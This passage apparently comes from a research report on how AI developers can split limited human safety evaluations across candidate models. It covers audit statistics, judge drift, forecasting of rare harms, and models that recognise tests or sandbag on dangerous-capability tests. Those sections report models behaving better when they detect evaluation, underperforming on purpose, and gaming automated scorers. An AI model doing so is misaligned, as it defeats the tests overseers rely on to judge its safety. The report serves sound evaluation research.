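Suppose people audit 30 models that passed the check and find no failures. If a share $p$ of all models that passed were dangerous, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{30}$. This falls to 5% when $p$ is 9.5%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 10%. After $n$ audits with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the rate is roughly $3/n$.

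Even if only 10% of the models that pass the check are dangerous, the check can miss a much larger share of all the dangerous models. If 13 models pass, a 10% rate would mean 1.3 misses. If the check catches 1.6 dangerous models on average, it could be missing about 45% of them (1.3 of 2.9).

The developer has only 13 passed models in any case, so it would have to combine audits from several releases to reach 30, and assume that the check works equally well for all of them. For a small group, Tang and colleagues give an exact limit, which takes into account that each audit leaves fewer models unchecked. With a one-sided confidence level of 95%, it gives:

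| Passed models audited, with no failures | Cost in units | Dangerous models that the 13 could still include |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 200 | Up to 5 |
| 6 | 300 | Up to 3 |
| 8 | 400 | Up to 2 |
| 11 | 550 | Up to 1 |
| 12 | 600 | Up to 1 |
| 13 | 650 | 0 |

After testing the seven flagged models, the developer could run 11 audits if it spent its entire human budget on one objective. Even 12 clean audits would not rule out a danger in the last model. Auditing a few models can therefore reveal that a check is bad, but it can't show that the check is good enough to clear the rest.

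Tang and colleagues also tested a version that uses a first round of audits to choose which passed cases to focus on next. It gave more precise results when misses were concentrated among cases with higher predicted risk, but helped little when the risk scores were uninformative. Tang and colleagues assume human reviewers make no mistakes.

Auditing an individual answer uses less of the budget than auditing a whole model, but the same arithmetic applies. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that ruling out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 prompts without a harmful answer. At 2 units per expert grade, that would use 598 units. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% would take about 3,000 prompts and 6,000 units.

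Kaur also shows that a clean result provides little evidence when the harm is rare. Suppose a developer wants to know whether the harm rate is 1% or 0.5%. A clean result on 520 prompts reduces the odds of the higher rate by a factor of 14. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result reduces them by a factor of only 1.3.

Skilled red-teaming can do better if it reliably distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones. In one of Kaur's examples, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign would reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the campaign succeeded equally often against both, its failure would provide no evidence of safety. Developers rarely know these rates, so they would have to estimate them by running the campaign against models they already know to be safe or unsafe.

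### When models are selected or trained to pass the check

The error rates so far apply only if nobody has used the check to shape the models. Suppose a developer keeps fine-tuning a dangerous model until it passes. If each new version is still dangerous and has an independent 20% chance of slipping through, there is a 67% chance that at least one of the first five will pass. The check still catches 80% of dangerous versions, but the developer sends forward the one it missed.

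Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much repeated selection inflates a score. They had language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving maths problems. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the researchers kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of test items. They then compared the final score on those items with accuracy on 600 others:

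| Test items used for selection | Excess of the final score over accuracy on other items |
|---|---|
| 16 | 13 to 20 percentage points |
| 256 | 1 to 5 percentage points |

If every round used new items, the average overstatement for the best of $K$ versions would be

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal values. For 20 candidates, $\kappa_K$ is 1.87. If their scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 and half the variance is noise, the winner's score is about 0.09 too high. The formula does not cover later rounds on the same items, because the current version's score already includes luck from earlier rounds.

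Stricter rules for accepting a new version did not reliably improve the final results. Keeping 64 items out of the selection process and using them to compare the first and last versions removed the average bias in the reported gain, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points. A developer can likewise keep some of its automated safety tests away from the engineers who choose between checkpoints.

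However, Hu and Tang studied selection on tasks with known answers, and fresh items show only whether a model's success was specific to the old ones. If fine-tuning teaches a model to write in a style that a judge wrongly rates as honest, the model will get high scores on fresh prompts too. Hu and Tang mention the corresponding problem in training, called *reward-model over-optimisation*, in which a model learns to get high scores from an automated scorer while getting worse at what the scorer was supposed to measure.

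Training of this kind can also greatly weaken a high correlation. Suppose an automated honesty score is the sum of true honesty and an unrelated bonus for style. If the standard deviation across candidates is 0.20 for honesty and 0.10 for the bonus, the score has a correlation of 0.89 with true honesty. After training against the check, the standard deviation might be only 0.05 for honesty but 0.20 for the bonus, which would lower the correlation to 0.24. A developer that relied on the old figure would trust the new ranking far too much, so it needs human grades collected after the training.

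### Detecting a change in the judge

A check can also change while the candidate models stay the same. Many judges are commercial language models, which their providers may update without notice. If the new version is more lenient, a candidate that would have been flagged last month may pass.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes detecting this with an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of answers that people have already graded. The current judge rescores these answers at regular intervals. The answers and human grades stay the same, so a lasting shift in the average gap between the judge's scores and the human grades must come from the judge.

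Testing for a shift after every new score makes a false alarm more likely, because each test is another chance of one. Li found that a common method, which tests the most recent scores at the 5% level each time, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's detector instead starts with the number 1 and updates it after each score, multiplying it by more than 1 if the score suggests a shift and by less than 1 if it does not. If the judge has not changed, the chance that this number ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, however often the developer checks. Li uses a limit above 10 when tracking several quality ratings at once.

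In one experiment, Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which raised average scores by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchor answers and one anchor score for every five new items, the detector detected the change in all 60 runs, after a median of 498 items. With 50 anchors and one score for every 20 items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs. On a second set of data, it detected the change in 50 of 60 runs with the larger anchor set.

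With too few anchors, a team can also mistake a change in the judge for a change in the product. When Li made the judge much harsher and used the smaller anchor set, the monitoring system attributed the lower scores to a worse product in 48 of 60 runs. The developer in the 20-candidate example might then use human evaluations to investigate models that had not changed.

Grading 200 anchor answers would use 400 units of this developer's budget, but it could reuse the grades for every later model. Having the judge score the answers again takes only 4 units, so the developer could do this before each batch of candidates and compare the new scores with the old ones. If individual scores typically move by 0.2 at random, the average over 200 anchors has a standard error of 0.014, so a shift of 0.05 would be clearly larger than random variation.

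Anchors can't show whether an unchanged judge handles new kinds of answers well, so the developer still needs human grades of each new model's own answers.

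## Which assumptions of the optimisation methods hold for AI models?

The optimisation methods rest on five assumptions about the things they measure. Engineers can often take these for granted, but AI developers can't:

| Assumption | Methods that depend on it most |
|---|---|
| Similar candidates get similar scores | Gaussian process surrogates |
| Strength on one objective can make up for weakness on another | Weighted sums and hypervolume |
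| A candidate's average result is what matters | Best-arm identification, corrected judge scores |
| Testing does not change the candidate's behaviour | All of them |
| Human evaluations have stable prices and repeatable results | Cost-weighted acquisition functions |

### Do similar models behave alike?

A Gaussian process uses one candidate's result to predict another's, so it needs a description of the candidates under which similar ones get similar scores. For capabilities, language models often have one. *Data Mixture Optimization* (Yen, Siah and colleagues, 2025) trained 472 language models on different mixtures of five kinds of text and described each mixture by its proportions. Predicting the losses (prediction errors on unseen text) of models with a billion parameters from other models of that size gave an $R^2$ between 0.66 and 0.86, depending on the text. Adding results from models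 with 700 million parameters raised it to between 0.92 and 0.99. In a simulation based on these runs, a multi-fidelity method that could also choose the model size found a good mixture at least 2.6 times as fast as standard methods. However, each run lasted only 196 training steps, and the best mixture changed with model size.

Merged models also have a simple description. Merging combines the internal weights of trained models, for example by taking $x\theta_1+(1-x)\theta_2$, so a single number $x$ can specify a candidate. Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, searched for merges that were good at mathematics, following instructions and, in some cases, coding. Bayesian optimisation reached a higher average hypervolume than random search in 11 of 12 comparisons. The gain was small when one number described the merge and often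 much larger when several did. Bayesian optimisation also had a slight advantage, because it evaluated 4 to 18 initial merges on top of the 100 allowed to each method.

*Surrogate Benchmarks for Model Merging Optimization* (Akizuki, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that surrogates predict the performance of merged models well. But fitting a surrogate requires resource-intensive measurements of merged models, as *SLIM* (2026) points out. The developer in the 20-candidate example has 18 results from human evaluations, compared with the more than 100 results per search that Agarwal and colleagues had.

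Safety can change much more abruptly than these capability scores. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models to write insecure code and tested whether they also became hostile or deceptive on unrelated topics, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and showed no significant misalignment, but its behaviour then deteriorated sharply. Results also varied with the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. Llama-3.1-70B became significantly misaligned with one seed but not with another. Qwen3-235B became misaligned with both, but its last safe checkpoint was at step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other.

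A Gaussian process can badly underestimate the chance of such a break. In the earlier example, a good human result for checkpoint A raised the predicted honesty of the next checkpoint, B, to 0.73 with a standard deviation of 0.14. That prediction puts the chance that B's true score is below 0.20 at about 1 in 13,000. If one fine-tuning run in ten produces a sharp break, the real chance could be hundreds of times higher, and an acquisition function would assign little value to testing B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that testing intermediate checkpoints gives limited assurance about the final one for this reason.

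Checkpoints are still useful despite these breaks. Schreiber and Goldstein ran automated tests on many of them and could stop training before misalignment appeared, while keeping an average of 93% of the task performance. A developer can do the same at 1 unit per check, then send the checkpoints on either side of a sudden change to human evaluators. It can also use best-arm methods, which treat each candidate separately and so don't need neighbours to be alike, but they give no information about untested candidates.

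### Safety requirements as limits

It makes sense to trade speed against cost, but unusual honesty shouldn't lead a developer to accept a model that is dangerous in biology. Developers' policies often use thresholds instead, such as OpenAI's High and Critical levels.

Constrained optimisation looks for the best candidate among those that meet every limit. A common acquisition function, which *Predictive Entropy Search for Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2015) describes, multiplies expected improvement by the probability of meeting the limits:

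$$\alpha(x) = \text{EI}(x)\,\prod_{k=1}^{K} P\big(c_k(x)\ge 0\big)$$

Here $c_k(x)$ is the margin by which candidate $x$ meets limit $k$. Suppose the developer wants the most useful model that meets its limits on biology, cyberattacks and honesty. Model P has an expected improvement in usefulness of 0.05 and chances of 90%, 50% and 40% of meeting the three limits, so its value is 0.05 × (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.009. Model Q has an expected improvement of only 0.02 but chances of 95%, 90% and 90%, so its value is 0.02 × (0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.015. The developer therefore evaluates Q first.

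At the start, the developer may not know of any model that meets all the limits, and so has no baseline to improve on. *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints* (2014) recommends ignoring usefulness in that case and testing the candidate most likely to meet every limit.

Palazzolo and colleagues assume that a limit means the same thing for cheap and expensive measurements and that results have no noise. This suits some engineering limits, but not a safety limit that a model can meet on the automated check and miss with people. *Constrained Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization with Automatic Stop Condition* (Zanjani Foumani and Bostanabad, 2025) allows for this difference by fitting a surrogate to each limit that combines the cheap and expensive results. However, its acquisition function treats a candidate as meeting a limit whenever the average prediction meets it. A model with a predicted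 score of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.15 would count, even though it has a 47% chance of falling short. A safety team should keep the surrogates but use each candidate's probability of meeting the limit instead of its average prediction.

Noise increases the number of evaluations needed to verify that a model meets a limit. Suppose a human evaluation has a standard error of 0.10 and the developer has no other information. To be 95% confident that a model meets a minimum of 0.65 on one objective, the developer needs a result of at least 0.81. For the same confidence about all three objectives together, it needs about 0.86 on each. A model with a true score of 0.75 would need about five evaluations per objective before its average on each was likely to be convincing.

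Noise can also make an acquisition function work poorly. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) warns that one common version keeps retesting promising candidates until there is enough certainty that they meet the limits. With a budget of 18 evaluations, a single borderline model could use most of them.

*Fixed-Budget Constrained Best Arm Identification in Grouped Bandits* (2026) is the closest match to the developer's problem when the list of candidates is fixed. Its algorithm drops candidates in stages, needs no tuning, and did better than simple alternatives on several artificial problems, including with small budgets. *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility* (2025) covers the related case in which separate tests are needed to check whether a candidate meets the limits.

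### Rare harm and the average

Suppose model A gives a harmful answer to any dangerous request 0.1% of the time. Model B always gives a harmful answer to one phrasing in 1,000 and never to the others. Both have an average harm rate of 0.1%, but anyone who finds such a phrasing can misuse B at will. Experts who grade 25 random answers from either model would have only a 2.5% chance of seeing a failure.

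Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict failures that are too rare to appear in testing. They start from a query's *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the model's answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. This can be one in a million even if every answer so far has been safe. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each query in the test set.
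2. Convert it to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line. The highest score to expect among $n$ queries is the one that a share $1/n$ exceeds, so $\psi_n = -(\log n + b)/a$.

For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, which is two-thirds of its previous value. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two-thirds again, giving 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore succeed about 1.7% of the time ($10^{-1.78}$).

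Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 automatically written queries for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast what would happen with many more, and compared the method with fitting a bell curve to all the scores:

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, in powers of ten | Typical error with a bell curve |
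|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when it used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because that is quick to compute. A smaller test sampled full answers, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

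The forecasts assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and that the highest scores follow a straight line. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) used real user prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low, which is the dangerous direction, for all eleven models tested. One cause is that a small test set can lack a whole kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million gets past a model's safeguards, a million test prompts will probably include none, but ten billion prompts after release will include about 100. No method based only on the common prompts can predict the result if models respond differently to the rare ones.

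Looking for rare failures can also change which model looks safer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. The order of the two models changed after about 1,000 answers. Rewording had an even larger effect, with one rewritten request raising Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

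An automated judge, StrongREJECT, decided which of these answers were harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people considered most of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged to be harmless. With 10,000 attempts per request, a single false alarm is enough for the request to count as having drawn a harmful answer. False alarms can't explain all the results, since one of the five models had no flagged answer to 82% of the requests, but they could easily affect the order of two models as close as Llama and Qwen.

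A developer can combine the two kinds of testing. Software can sample thousands of answers, estimate which prompts carry the most risk and rank candidates by their worst cases. Experts can then judge whether the worst answers would help an attacker. Angell and colleagues reduced the sampling by a factor of 10 to 20 by drawing answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results. This method requires access to the model's weights, which a developer has but many outside testers don't.

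### Models that recognise tests

Unlike an aircraft wing in a wind tunnel, a language model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. Given one random transcript of each kind, the models would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

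A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between tests and real use in all six models it studied, which suggests that asking isn't necessary. Evidence on whether this awareness changes behaviour is mixed. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), some researchers changed how often models took covert actions by adding or removing reasoning about being tested. Others found at most small effects on the answers of open models, and one study found effects in different directions in different models.

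For its June 2026 system card, Anthropic tried suppressing three internal signals of test recognition in Mythos 5 across 200 simulated scenarios. Misaligned behaviour increased modestly, most clearly with one of the signals. Suppressing unrelated signals sometimes had effects of similar size, so test recognition may explain only part of the change. Anthropic also reports that earlier models have behaved in real use broadly as it expected from its tests. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

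Even a modest effect of test recognition matters when a developer compares candidates. Suppose two models misbehave in 10% of real conversations but never when they recognise a test. If the first recognises half of the tests, it misbehaves in 5% of all tests. If the second recognises 90%, it misbehaves in only 1% and looks five times safer. Because this bias differs by candidate, selecting the highest scorers favours the models that are best at recognising tests. Human evaluation removes the bias only if the experts' requests resemble real use more closely than the automated ones do.

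Realistic tests help to some extent. In Anthropic's measurements, Mythos 5 showed the fewest signs of recognising a test when the scenario was based on real coding sessions, though still more than in real use. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a model might also underperform on purpose. Anthropic had another model screen 2,440 transcripts of such tests and reviewed the nine most suspicious by hand. Anthropic found no concerning case from the final model, but in two transcripts a version trained not to refuse decided against trying hard to evade the screening of DNA orders. A developer that compares candidates only on such tests could wrongly conclude that a reluctant model is incapable.

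### Prices and results that change

Cost-weighted rules require the cost of a measurement in advance. Human evaluations can overrun, and their price also depends on what the developer has already bought. Suppose recruiting and briefing a panel costs 30 units and each evaluation then costs 20. One evaluation costs 50, as in the 20-candidate example, but six evaluations by the same panel cost 150 instead of 300. An acquisition function that prices every evaluation at 50 units would spread tests across too many panels.

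Repeating a simulation with the same settings usually gives the same answer, but manual red-teaming is hard to reproduce (*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2025). Experts disagree, and the practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) chose their human evaluators in different ways, with no common standard.

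In open-ended red-teaming, the test also changes as people discover new attacks, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation. If a team tests model A first and finds a powerful attack on the last day, model B will face that attack from the start and may look less safe for that reason alone. The developer can reduce this effect by having the team test candidates in random order and then try every successful attack on all of them.

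*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) describes a way to do that second step with fewer resources. OpenAI turned prompts from its human red-teamers into automated tests. For the image generator DALL-E 3, GPT-4 used these prompts as examples to write many more. This makes the attacks repeatable. However, according to *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), automated red-teaming often beats people at finding failures within a test's scope, but tests provide no information about dangers outside their scope. Human evaluations are therefore most valuable when experts are free to try things that the automated checks don't cover.

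### Dividing the 18 evaluations

Suppose the developer wants to release one of its 20 candidates, which must meet a minimum on all three objectives. Earlier results suggest that automated and human scores have a correlation of about 0.5. A reasonable division is:

| Use | Human evaluations | Cost in units |
|---|---|---|
| Test four leading candidates on all three objectives | 12 | 600 |
| Audit randomly chosen candidates that the checks screened out | 3 | 150 |
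| Repeat evaluations of the likely winner with different experts | 3 | 150 |

The leading candidates should be those with the best constrained acquisition values. Each needs testing on every objective, because failing any one rules it out. Testing six candidates instead of four would use the whole budget and gain little. For honesty alone, with accurate human results, it would raise the average true score of the best candidate tested from about 0.92 to about 0.94.

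The audits, one for each objective, are meant to reveal a check that is badly wrong. If the check greatly underrates a quarter of the screened-out candidates on each objective, three audits have a 58% chance of including at least one such case. Three results that match the check's predictions would rule out only an error rate above 63%.

One surprising audit result is not a reason to discard the check. Even if the check had a correlation of 0.5 with human results, a screened-out candidate would get a better human result than a randomly chosen leader about 29% of the time, compared with 50% if the check were useless. If the audited candidate beats a leader on all three objectives, the odds that the check is useless rise about fivefold.

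Repeating the winning model's evaluation on each objective gives results that don't include the luck that helped it win. Averaging the two independent evaluations also reduces the standard error from 0.10 to 0.07, so the developer needs averages of about 0.80 instead of 0.86 to be 95% confident that the model meets all three limits. If the two results differ a lot, the developer should rely more on the second. Different experts must do the repeats, since the original ones might make the same mistake again.

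This plan takes 31 days, including one for the automated checks, if each objective has a panel that can test three models at once. In the first round, each panel should test two leaders and the audited candidate. This leaves nine evaluations to use if the results change the plan.

If the goal is to find dangerous models, the developer should concentrate on the cases that the checks flag, one objective at a time. With the error rates used earlier, the checks flag 21 cases and pass 39. A test of a flagged case has a 23% chance of revealing a danger, compared with 3% for a random audit of a passed case. The developer could test 15 flagged cases and audit three passed ones, with no planned repeats. It would find about 0.6 fewer dangers on average than if it used those three audits to test flagged cases instead, but only audits can check the error rates behind the 3% figure. The developer can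 treat the six untested flagged cases, and any borderline results, as dangerous until it has better evidence.

If the checks prove uninformative, there are no meaningful leaders and no reason to audit the rest, so the developer should choose candidates at random or using other evidence. It should then test one objective at a time and drop each candidate at its first failure. Suppose each candidate has an independent 50% chance of passing each test. Testing all three objectives together would cover six candidates and have a 55% chance of finding one that passes everything. Testing in sequence takes an average of 1.75 evaluations per candidate, so the same budget covers about ten candidates and raises the chance to 74%. This uses the whole budget, so repeating tests to confirm a narrow pass would require more money.

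A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that tested such a division on real human safety evaluations. In the closest experiment, Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to allocate a fixed computing budget between two automated red-teamers, one that needed less compute and one that was more capable. Across 223 settings, the forecasts were right about the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was better more often. When the options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.
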